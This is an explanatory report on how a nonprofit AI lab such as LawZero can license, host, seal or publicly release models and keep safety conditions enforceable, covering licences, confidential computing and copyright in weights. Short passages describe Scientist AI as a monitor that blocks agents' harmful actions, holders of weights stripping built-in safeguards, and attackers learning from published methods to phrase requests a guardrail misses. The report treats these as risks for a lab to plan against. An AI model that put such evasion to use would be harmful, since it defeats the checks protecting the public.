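# Licensing, spin-offs and commercial subsidiaries: how a nonprofit AI lab can get its models used and keep its safety conditions in force

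## What a nonprofit AI lab can hand over, and by which routes

A nonprofit AI lab is a research organisation that builds artificial-intelligence systems and has no shareholders to receive its profits. It can choose only to publish its results, as many academic groups do. If it wants companies, hospitals or governments to run its systems, it has to license the technology, sell access to it, set up its own company or let a separate company take it to market. Each of these routes puts part of the work in other people's hands. A lab set up out of concern that AI is dangerous will therefore want to attach safety conditions, which are terms that limit what a user may do with a model or require a protective measure. These conditions have little effect if the lab cannot enforce them after the handover.

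### LawZero, a lab that has not yet chosen

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, faces this choice now. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, launched it in June 2025 out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. In its launch release, LawZero (2025) said it was a nonprofit in order to insulate itself from market and government pressures, and that AI should be a "global public good".

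LawZero's main project is Scientist AI. Leading AI companies increasingly build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as writing and running code with little supervision. Scientist AI would instead only estimate how probable an answer to a question is. It would have no goals of its own and would not try to please or persuade the person asking. In July 2026 the lab announced a paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), with a mathematical framework for this claim.

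The first planned use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail on other companies' agents. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and block the action if that probability crosses a threshold. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. Bengio thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so it may be expensive to build. At the launch, he planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI labs to pay for training at the scale of the largest commercial models, according to a Guardian interview relayed in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

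A year later the plan was still open. Patriquin (2026) interviewed LawZero's managers for *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, an article in The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Catherine Saine, the vice-president of development and operations, told him the lab saw "multiple pathways" by which people might end up using its work. The immediate aim was a tool that attaches to existing models. She could also imagine companies such as Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, integrating LawZero's core methodology into what they have already built, though Patriquin reported no agreement with Cohere. "Maybe at the end", she said, LawZero would have a whole new model as an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

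These pathways differ in what LawZero would hand over. It could run an attachable guardrail on its own machines and give customers only the verdicts. If Cohere built the method into its own models, LawZero would hand over know-how and probably code, and Cohere would hold the finished product. If LawZero offered a complete model of its own, it would become a vendor with customers to supply and support.

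Two undated job advertisements suggest that LawZero is preparing for some kind of commercial activity. The product manager in *Technical Product Manager (Applied Research)* would talk to industry partners about their needs and, as the technology matures, help to "acquire customers". The lawyer in *Legal Counsel* would help to establish an intellectual property strategy and draft "IP and data licensing agreements". That phrase covers licences LawZero takes from others as well as licences it grants, so it is weak evidence of a licensing programme. Neither the launch release nor the lab's home page sets out licence terms or a plan for a subsidiary or spin-off. The closest is a clause in LawZero's *Website Privacy Notice* (2025) under which the lab may sell or transfer all or part of its assets or merge with another entity. Such clauses are routine in privacy notices, so this one is not evidence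 of what LawZero intends.

Revenue does not seem to be the motive. Sam Ramadori, the co-president who runs LawZero day to day, told Patriquin that the staff would still celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. But he also expected LawZero to grow from roughly 40 people to 100 within a year and to well over 300 later, and it will need money to pay them.

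Donors have funded LawZero so far, and it had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Hemmadi's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in February 2026 that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer". In a joint declaration that month, Canada and Germany also named the lab's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

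On 16 September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries would provide up to C$300 million for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. That figure is a ceiling, although BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported the full amount as secured. The announcement gives no payment schedule or split between the two countries, and LawZero did not say what rights the governments would get in the results.

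The ceiling is still more than five times what philanthropists had given by August 2025, and taking government money is hard to reconcile with the wish to be insulated from government pressure. In the same announcement, Solomon spoke of building AI "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty. A lab that promises its donors a global public good and its government funders sovereign capacity may find that the licensees who suit one promise don't suit the other.

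In January 2026, before the money arrived, Bengio raised a version of this problem in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). He said that even a safe method could do damage "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that LawZero would have to decide whom to work with, how to share the work, and how to stop it from becoming "a tool of domination". This worry is especially strong for a predictor that has no goals. If Scientist AI works as Bengio hopes, it will not scheme against the people who run it, but it will also not refuse them on its own account. Whoever holds it could use its forecasts about chemistry or an opponent's next move. This kind of technical safety deals with the danger from the model but not the danger from the user, which only a guardrail or an enforceable condition can reduce.

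Bengio looks to the board for help with those decisions. In January LawZero (2026) named six directors: Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, as chair; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Valérie Pisano, the head of Mila; Sir John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce; and Bengio himself. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, was the first member of a separate advisory council. By September the lab also listed Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand, among the members of the two bodies. LawZero calls the board independent, and most of its members are, but Bengio directs the lab's research and Pisano's institute is the lab's operating partner. The board can refuse a bad licensee, but its power over one it has already accepted depends on what the lab kept back or wrote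 into the contract.

### What there is to hand over

An AI lab owns several different things, and a different branch of law protects each:

- Published methods, such as a training procedure described in a paper, have protection only if the lab obtains a patent, which lets it stop others from using the invention for about twenty years.
- Code has copyright from the moment someone writes it, but copyright covers the text of the program and leaves others free to write their own program that does the same job.
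- Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are a trade secret for as long as the lab keeps them confidential; whether copyright covers them too is unsettled.
- Hosted answers, which users receive while the lab runs the model on machines it controls, come under contract, namely the terms that each user accepts.
- Data can be a trade secret, and copyright may protect an original selection or arrangement of it, but in practice the lab relies mostly on contract.
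- The name of the lab or the model is a trademark, so the lab can forbid others to sell under it.

Of the things a lab can hand over, the weights matter most. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the lab's help or knowledge. The law protects the weights as a trade secret only while the lab takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, and once they are on the open internet the lab cannot make them secret again.

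Research labs routinely publish their methods, which has a similar effect. Anyone may use an idea from a paper unless a patent prevents it, and in Europe an inventor who publishes before filing usually loses the chance of a patent. (Canada and the United States give inventors a year.) If LawZero's original plan succeeds and others scale up a method from its papers, they won't have to pay it a fee or adopt its guardrails. Publication is the quickest way to get a safety method used, but it gives the lab the least control over who uses it. That may well be acceptable for a technique that only makes models safer, but the decision is harder if the method also makes them more capable.

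The rights also differ in whom they bind. A lab can enforce a patent or copyright against anyone, including people who never dealt with it, but it can enforce a contract only against a party that agreed to it. If a drug company promises to keep a guardrail on and then passes the model's weights to a partner, that promise doesn't bind the partner. The lab needs either another right it can enforce against the partner or a contract term requiring the company to impose the same conditions on any partner.

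A trademark looks minor beside the other things a lab can hand over, but the lab keeps it even after publishing its weights online. The lab can still object if someone removes the guardrail and sells the result under the lab's name, though the seller can choose a new name.

A lab can also pass on only the rights it holds. Bengio said at LawZero's launch that the lab would use open-source AI models in training its system. Such models have their own licences, and a lab that builds on one must follow its terms when it passes the result on. It must do the same with the terms on data from a hospital or a publisher.

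### Four routes to a user

A licence is permission to do something the lab could otherwise forbid, such as copying its code or running its weights. The lab can grant it to one company under a negotiated contract or to everyone under standard terms. Either way, the licensee, rather than the lab, runs the model.

In a hosted service, the lab keeps the weights, runs the model on its own machines, and sells predictions in answer to questions that customers send over the internet. The lab can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it has to pay for the computers and keep them running. The infrastructure LawZero plans in Canada is for research, according to its announcement, and LawZero has not said it will serve customers from there.

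A wholly owned subsidiary is a company whose shares all belong to the nonprofit. It can hire salespeople, sign contracts and pay taxes like any other business, while the parent chooses its directors and receives its dividends. For example, the Mozilla Foundation owns the company that develops the Firefox browser.

A spin-off is a separate company formed to commercialise the nonprofit's work, usually with money from outside investors. The research nonprofits FutureHouse, in San Francisco, and Kyutai, in Paris, have each produced one. Investors bring far more capital than most nonprofits can raise, but they expect a return and a say in how the company earns it.

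A lab can combine these routes. It can set up a subsidiary or spin-off to supply its models to customers through licensing or hosting. Either kind of company needs a licence from the lab, and can then host the model or license it to others. A safety condition may therefore have to be included in two contracts to reach the user.

### Earning money without enriching insiders

Nonprofit status doesn't prevent a lab from charging for any of this. An incorporated nonprofit can sign contracts and own property in its own name, according to Charity Law Group's *What is a Nonprofit Organization in Canada?*, so it can own a patent or sell a licence. But it has to spend any surplus on its purpose rather than pass it to shareholders, as a company may.

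In Canada, how much business a nonprofit lab may do directly depends on its legal form. Tax law separates registered charities from "non-profit organizations", and the Council on Foundations (2021), an American association of grant-makers, notes that an organisation cannot be both. Mondaq's *Understanding registered charity status* explains that a non-profit organization may pursue any purpose except profit, while a charity must put its resources into purposes that the law recognises as charitable. The Canada Revenue Agency allows a non-profit organization to earn some profit if it is incidental to the organization's purpose, and most charities may run a business related to their purposes. LawZero calls itself a nonprofit, but its releases, job advertisements and privacy notice do not identify it as either kind, and the privacy notice names the entity only as "LawZero".

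Both forms restrict private benefit to insiders. A non-profit organization loses its tax exemption if its income is available for the personal benefit of its members. For charities, Charity Law Group's *How to Start a Charity Organization for Youth in Canada* gives the usual rule that founders, board members and other individuals may receive no private benefit beyond reasonable pay for their services, though it is a law firm's guide for beginners and no substitute for the statute. United States tax law has a similar ban on what it calls private inurement. These rules exist because donors and taxpayers give up money for a public purpose, and the people who run the organization are best placed to divert it.

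A nonprofit lab can properly sell a licence for C$2 million and spend the money on researchers' salaries and computing. But if an unconnected company would have paid C$10 million, the lab has given the buyer's owners C$8 million. If one of the lab's directors owns a third of the buyer, the director's share of that gift is a private benefit. This problem arises most often with spin-offs, because the scientists who join the new company often receive shares in it. The nonprofit has to get a fair price for what it puts in, and directors who stand to gain should stay out of the decision.

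The ban on private benefit limits who may profit from a sale, but it is not a safety measure, because it does not restrict what the buyer does with the model. A lab could sell its weights to a stranger at full market price, with no conditions, without enriching any insider.

### A running example

From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a nonprofit lab has trained a scientific predictor. A chemist describes a compound, and the model gives the probability that it acts on a given target in the body and the probability that it poisons the patient. A second model acts as a guardrail, checking every request and answer and blocking those that look dangerous. A drug company wants to use the predictor to choose which candidate medicines to test. LawZero has announced no such deal, but it mentioned drug discovery as a possible use of Scientist AI when it received its grant from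 the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025).

The lab agrees, on three safety conditions:

1. The company keeps the guardrail switched on.
2. The company does no work on pathogens or toxins as weapons.
3. The company reports any incident to the lab within 72 hours.

The guardrail condition concerns the state of a machine, so whoever controls the machine can easily check it, including the lab if it hosts the model. But if the company holds a copy of the weights, one of its engineers can disconnect the guardrail in an afternoon, and the predictor will work as well as before.

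The ban on weapons work depends on the user's purpose, which is much harder to observe. A drug company has good reason to ask which compounds are poisonous, because it wants to discard them, but someone designing a weapon would ask the same question to find the most poisonous ones. A single request may look identical in both cases, so the lab would have to judge from the pattern of requests or from what it knows about the company.

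Reporting depends on the company noticing that something has gone wrong and being honest about it. The lab most needs to hear within 72 hours about incidents such as a leak of the weights to an outsider, which the company may be embarrassed to admit. If the company itself has broken one of the other conditions, reporting the incident means admitting its own breach.

The lab's choice of route determines who has to respond when a customer breaches the safety conditions. If the lab licenses the model directly or hosts it as a service, the lab is party to the contract and can act on a breach itself. If a wholly owned subsidiary signs the contract, the lab acts through the directors it appoints. If a spin-off signs, the people who decide whether to confront a paying customer about a disconnected guardrail may answer to investors who would rather keep the customer.

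## Choosing between hosted access, delivered weights and public release

A file of weights is both information, which its holder can copy and send to anyone, and a tool that can be used on a suitable computer. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, argued that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. He called this structured access. It needs use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting round the use controls by altering the system or building another version of it.

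Releasing only part of the information can fail as a compromise. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The release was unusable as it stood, but anyone who found a substitute for the missing code online had full use of the model. Holding back part of the predictor would probably fail in the same way, because its safe and dangerous uses draw on the same knowledge.

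The lab can better enforce its safety conditions by controlling where the model runs and who holds a copy. It can keep the model on its own machines, seal a copy inside the customer's hardware, deliver the weights to a named customer, or release them publicly.

### Hosted access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several grades of hosted access. People can type requests into an application, or customers' software can send them through a programming interface (API). Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples). A drug company with a large library of compounds to screen would want an API.

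The host can monitor usage, limit request rates, investigate odd patterns, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or discontinue the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability. None of this needs the customer's cooperation. OpenAI hosted GPT-3, an early large language model, for approved customers. Shevlane describes how the company sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned (such as spam) and those it judged case by case, and could block users who broke the rules. The lab in the example could let the drug company score its own candidate medicines without review, and have a staff chemist review any request to rank compounds by toxicity. Capping the number of requests would also make it harder for a customer to train an imitation of the model on its answers.

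Even so, the lab sees only what passes through its machines, and a customer can copy the answers and use them for anything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, acknowledges that hosts have a limited view of downstream use. It adds that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards if the host lets them fine-tune it. The guardrail in the example is a separate model, so fine-tuning the predictor would leave it intact, but the lab would still have to test whether the guardrail recognises dangerous answers from the altered predictor.

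Shevlane thought hosting might cost too much for many academic labs and suggested a shared hub that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who gets access to what. A much cheaper option is to share only the model's outputs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, DeepMind gave biologists the protein structures that AlphaFold 2 had predicted for the virus, without building a service for querying the model. A lab with three or four customers could similarly accept a list of compounds, run them through its model overnight and send back a spreadsheet. This is slow, but a staff member sees every job.

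A customer using hosted access gives up privacy, since the compounds it asks about reveal which medicines it is developing, perhaps before it has filed for patents. It also depends on the lab's prices and rules. The lab can discontinue the model, which helps it stop misuse, but an honest customer could also lose access if the lab goes bankrupt or changes its mind. A drug company may therefore hesitate to rely on a grant-funded lab for a programme that may last ten years.

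Updates can also disrupt a project midway, because a new version of the predictor may score the same compound differently. The lab can reduce this disruption by keeping the old predictor available and updating only the guardrail.

### A sealed copy in the customer's hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot look into. This technique, called confidential computing, could let a lab deliver a working model to a customer without disclosing the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, while confidential computing also protects it during computation.

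*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes hardware that encrypts memory with keys the machine's operator never holds and detects tampering with that memory. Through attestation, the hardware also produces a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which someone elsewhere can check before trusting the machine.

A lab could use attestation to enforce the guardrail condition. It would package the predictor and the guardrail as one program and encrypt the weights. When the drug company starts the program, the hardware measures it and sends the signed result to the lab. The lab's server compares this measurement with that of the approved package and sends the decryption key only if they match. If an engineer has removed the guardrail, the measurements won't match and the predictor stays encrypted.

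The lab could also make the key expire every month, much like the time-limited licence keys Shevlane discusses for software on users' own machines. To update the model, it would approve a new package and stop renewing keys for the old one. To withdraw the model, it would stop renewing keys altogether.

Parts of this design already exist. MLCapsule, a system published in 2021, runs a model in an isolated environment on the user's device, so that the inputs stay local and the provider's weights stay secret, according to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026). *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft sells a cloud service that runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model and its software. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026)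 proposes going further by tying licensed weights to a single device.

The loss of speed seems small if the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server, which had eight Nvidia B200 processors, with the protection on and off. Protection reduced the number of answers per second by about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, but by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software that nobody had adapted. A lab without specialist engineers might therefore lose much more than 3 per cent. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. They also assumed that the protection was secure and measured only its effect on speed.

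Security is the weaker point, because the customer has physical access to the server. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that protected hardware is not designed to resist an attacker with such access. A drug company is unlikely to attack its own server to steal a model it has already paid for, but a government laboratory might. The lab can reduce this risk by requiring that the sealed copy run in a cloud company's data centre, where the customer cannot open the machine and the cloud company cannot read its contents.

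Sealing also hides the customer's requests from the lab, which still knows which program is running. This is the main attraction for the drug company, because it keeps its compounds secret. But if the guardrail has to detect a suspicious pattern over several weeks, it must do so inside the sealed program, and the lab will learn of the pattern only if the customer has agreed to let the program send alerts.

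The lab and the customer will also disagree about how long a key should last. A customer worried about continuity will want a key that works for years, but the lab cannot withdraw the model until the key expires.

### Delivered weights

When a lab delivers the weights, the licensee gets a copy and runs it as it likes, subject to a contract. The lab sees only what the licensee reports and what an auditor finds. It cannot shut the model off remotely, and an update takes effect only if the licensee installs it. To withdraw the model, the lab has to ask the licensee to delete it and trust that this was done, because the lab cannot search every disk and backup. People who hold a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards, and Tse and colleagues warn that they may also weaken those safeguards by accident when they adapt the model to their own data.

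The lab still has the contract, whose force depends on its wording, and it knows who the licensee is. A known licensee has a reputation to lose and will probably want the next version of the model. The lab can refuse to supply that version, or stop technical support, without going to court. These threats work well if the licensee depends on regular improvements, but badly if it needs only the copy it already has.

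Delivering the weights saves the lab the cost of running the model, but the lab has to pay for lawyers, vetting applicants and audits. The risk of a leak also grows with every licensee, because the weights can leak from each one's network. If each licensee independently has a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among ten licensees is about 18 per cent. After a leak, the conditions that the other nine accepted do little to protect the public, since a wrongdoer can use the leaked copy.

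Delivery of the weights has the fewest drawbacks for the customer of any private arrangement. The customer keeps its requests secret, can work without an internet connection and can go on using the model if the lab closes, but it has to buy and run the machines. Some customers, especially governments, may insist on having their own copy.

### Public release

With public release, anyone can download the weights, usually from a site such as Hugging Face. The lab then loses a host's control over the downloaded copies and cannot choose who uses them. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to rescind access and to monitor use among the distinctive properties of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues add that the skill required is only a partial barrier to misuse, because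 one capable team can publish an altered copy that anyone can run.

Public release costs the lab very little, and users lose only a guaranteed source of support. The lab can attach a use-restricted licence, which lets anyone copy the model but forbids listed uses. The table shows how the example's three conditions would fare under each option.

| Option | The guardrail stays on | No weapons work | Incidents reach the lab within 72 hours |
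|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The lab runs the guardrail itself and can update it at once. | The lab sees every request and can judge the pattern, but it cannot follow the answers. | The lab can detect incidents on its own machines. It needs a report only if something goes wrong at the customer's end. |
| Sealed copy | The lab gives no key to a package without the guardrail. This works as long as the hardware resists attack. | The guardrail blocks requests that look dangerous. The lab learns of patterns only if the package sends alerts. | The package can report technical faults automatically. The customer has to report the rest. |
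| Delivered weights | The company promises to keep it on, and the lab can check by audit. | The company promises, and the lab relies on vetting and audits. | The company has to report, even when it is at fault. |
| Public release | Anyone can run the predictor without it. | A licence can forbid the work, but the lab does not know who the users are. | The lab may hear from researchers or the press, or never. |

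### How use-restricted licences have fared

The best-known use-restricted licences for AI are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. They grew out of *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which proposed adding clauses on users' behaviour to software and model licences. A typical open version lets people use, change and share the model free of charge. Its flow-down clause requires anyone who passes on the model, or a new model based on it, to impose the same use restrictions on the recipients. The lab therefore depends on each distributor to include those restrictions. For example, if a software company builds the lab's model into a product for hospitals, the company should bind the hospitals to them.

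Mitchell (2023) criticised one widely used version, Open RAIL-M, for leaving this chain too weak. He wrote that a stronger licence could clearly bind users to the restrictions and require downstream developers to enforce them and report suspected violations back up the chain. It could also let people harmed by misuse enforce the terms themselves.

Standard clauses would cover only part of what the lab in the example wants. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) analysed 77 clauses from seven licences and found that nearly all of them prohibit a use. A ban on weapons work fits that form, but the lab would have to write its own terms requiring licensees to keep a guardrail on and report incidents.

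Developers have adopted such licences in large numbers, though permissive ones, which allow almost any use, remain much more common. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12 per cent of the licensed models had behavioural restrictions, while 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source terms. In 308 licences made with an online generator, users seldom chose the optional clauses on warfare and bodily harm. The researchers support these licences but call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking".

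#### A nonprofit that loosened its own terms

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute, wrote one of the most ambitious sets of terms, the ImpACT licences, which rated every model or dataset as low, medium or high risk. According to AI2's summary, a licensee could use an item and build on it internally at any risk level. It could pass on low-risk items and their derivatives, but only the derivatives of medium-risk items, and neither high-risk items nor their derivatives.

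Where the licence allowed sharing, the licensee had to put the use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with its own users. The institute also asked developers to publish a short report on each derivative. If a licensee broke the restrictions and did not fix the breach within 30 days, the institute could name it on its website. Dumas, Nam and colleagues acknowledged in *The AI2 ImpACT License Project* that such licences are technically difficult to enforce. They meant to rely mainly on community norms, supported by lawsuits.

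The institute planned to use the licences first for its language model OLMo. In August 2023 it released Dolma, the text collection used to train OLMo, under ImpACT terms. A second version of the licence for high-risk items took effect on 8 January 2024, according to AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024). But the institute released the first OLMo weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without behavioural restrictions, VentureBeat reported at the launch. In April 2024 it moved Dolma to a licence that requires little more than attribution. It also released its later model OLMoE under an Apache licence, according to *OLMoE* (2024).

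Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains why Dolma's terms changed. Researchers had found unexpected uses for the collection, such as working out which texts had gone into other companies' models, and wanted more flexible terms. The institute did not say that anyone had broken the restrictions or that it had failed to enforce them. The episode is therefore better evidence of how restrictions hinder honest users than of how they affect dishonest ones. It does suggest that when a nonprofit wants other researchers to use its work, they will press it to drop its conditions.

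#### A military use of Llama

Meta released its Llama models with a ban on uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 2024) reported that six Chinese researchers had nevertheless built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early Llama model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. Two researchers at a state aviation company had also used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

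Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and against its policy. Pomfret and Pang noted that the company had few ways to enforce that policy, because the models were public. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, made the same point about the military ban in the terms for Llama 3.

Reuters could not confirm what ChatBIT could do or whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, doubted that it was significant, since the researchers had added only 100,000 military dialogues. She had an interest in playing the matter down, but her figure came from the researchers' own paper. The case shows that a written ban failed to stop a well-resourced user outside the licensor's reach, though it doesn't prove that Llama gave the army a useful weapon. The breach became known only because the researchers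 published papers about their work, which a more secretive user would not do.

#### Terms that disappear along the chain

Many other users, with no military purpose, also lose track of the conditions. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced what happens to licence terms when programmers build models into applications. They collected records of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models from Hugging Face. They then selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched for their names in Python code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They analysed the code to exclude programs that mentioned a model only in a comment and never called it. This left roughly 136,000 software projects that used 6,999 models. They compared each project's licence with the licence of the model inside it.

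The model's licence conflicted with the project's in 35.5 per cent of about 362,000 links between a model and a project. In 85 per cent of these conflicts, a project with a permissive licence used a model with use restrictions. Only 0.4 per cent of the projects that used such models kept a licence of the same kind.

These figures depend heavily on how one reads the licences. Jewitt and colleagues assumed that an application must carry the model's original terms, even if its own code has another licence. When they applied two older sets of compatibility rules, which take less account of AI licences, they found conflicts in only 1.1 and 3.2 per cent of the links.

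A missing term also doesn't show that anyone has misused the model. A programmer may put a permissive licence on her own code while her program downloads the model from Hugging Face, where the original terms are still posted. But someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn of the restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, found a similar drift from restrictive to permissive terms when developers build new models from existing ones. It traced links between models and did not examine applications, so it supports the general finding without relying on the same compatibility rules.

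#### No lawsuit on record

Apparently nobody has gone to court to enforce a behavioural clause in a model licence. Henderson and Lemley (2025) wrote in early 2025 that no model creator had sought damages or an injunction under such terms. The only enforcement they found was the suspension of some accounts, which hosts can do. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) quotes an interviewee who still considered responsible-AI licences insufficiently tested in court and feared that they create a "false sense of security". The remark does not rule out a recent lawsuit, but labs evidently had no well-known precedent to rely on.

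The clauses can be useful despite the lack of lawsuits. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* says that lawyers in software companies routinely examine licence terms before their colleagues use the software. A large drug company would probably do the same and either comply or ask for different terms. The paper also says that a developer with limited resources may struggle to enforce a licence against a large corporation. A use-restricted licence therefore works best on careful organisations, which are seldom the ones a safety-minded lab worries about most.

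### When openness is worth the loss of control

There are still good reasons to release weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about a model, look for biases and test its safeguards under realistic conditions. Some safety research, especially on how a model works internally, needs the weights. Hospitals can run the model without sending patients' data elsewhere, and communities can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues give all these reasons and add that open weights distribute power beyond a few rich companies and countries. Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models, so it has an interest in the case for release, but the benefits are real and a nonprofit that promises a public good should take them seriously.

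The most contested argument is about power. Hosted access lets the lab decide who can use a model, and the lab may be wrong, biased or under pressure from a government. Shevlane replied that open release gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. Organisations that already have money, data or legal authority may gain the most from open release, just as police officers gain the most from the general availability of handcuffs. He suggested that regulators or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead of the developer.

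This is a good answer to the claim that openness makes power more equal. It is a less convincing answer to the fear that a single host may fail or come under political control, because a regulator can come under political control too, and downloaded copies at least remain available if the lab that made them closes.

A free download does not reach everyone. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a system from giving people access to it, which also depends on resources and on how usable the system is. A small hospital without powerful computers may get more from a subsidised hosted service than from weights it cannot run. The hardware needed to run large models also limits misuse, but only by people who cannot afford it.

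A lab considering public release should ask how much danger the release would add to that from models already available. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in OpenAI's 2025 tests of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Other open models scored about as well, so on this measure the release added little danger.

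But developers can repeat this argument indefinitely, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up in this way. A specialised lab also has to make the comparison within its own field. A toxicity predictor may be far ahead of anything public even if the lab is tiny and the model can't hold a conversation.

Recent proposals offer alternatives to a single choice between open and closed release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep open weights for less capable systems but rule them out for the most capable ones. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then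 the company broadened access through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

The order matters because a lab can release a model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Starting with hosted access lets it learn what customers ask for, and which requests its guardrail misses, while it can still act on what it learns. But the people who would benefit from the weights have to wait in the meantime.

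### Publishing the method

A lab can also keep the weights to itself and publish a paper that explains how to build the model. This slows imitators down, since they need data, computing power and skill, but without a patent the lab cannot attach conditions to what they build.

Publishing a method is right when its benefit depends on other developers adopting it and it adds little dangerous capability. A better guardrail is the clearest example, because most AI agents will run without it if only one small lab's customers have it. LawZero's original plan to have richer institutions scale up its method requires this kind of publication. Publication is also right when outsiders have to check a safety claim before anyone should rely on it. A hospital or a regulator has no reason to take a lab's word that its guardrail works, and researchers who understand the method are more likely to find its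 mistakes.

The lab can release different parts of its work on different terms. In the running example, it could publish a paper explaining how the guardrail estimates danger, along with the guardrail's test results, while hosting the predictor and keeping the toxicity data private. Attackers will also read the paper and may learn how to phrase requests that the guardrail fails to block. The lab could make this harder by sharing the guardrail's weights and exact blocking threshold with only a few trusted testers.

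## Writing safety conditions that a court can enforce

Once the drug company in the example has its own copy of the weights, it can disconnect the guardrail, and the lab may have to sue. The lab then needs a legal right that covers the broken condition, a defendant who owes it a legal duty, and a remedy worth having. American courts have decided most of the leading cases on software licences, so most of what follows is American law.

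### Does anyone own the weights?

If nobody has copyright in a model's weights, a copyright licence for them has nothing to permit, and breaking its terms can't be infringement.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that American law probably gives no copyright in weights. Their first reason is that copyright needs a human author. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt for an image generator to instructions for a commissioned artist, and does not treat the person who wrote the prompt as the author of the picture. Similarly, a lab chooses the training data and the method, but an algorithm sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Their second reason is that the Copyright Act excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure a model uses to turn a question into an answer.

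The best argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect compiled programs, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though people can't read them. Someone who downloads weights copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas weights aren't translated from human-written code. They also doubt that a lab could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. Most developers collect data with automated tools, which may involve too little creativity for copyright. A lab whose chemists chose each experiment by hand would have a better claim to the dataset, but not necessarily to a model trained on it.

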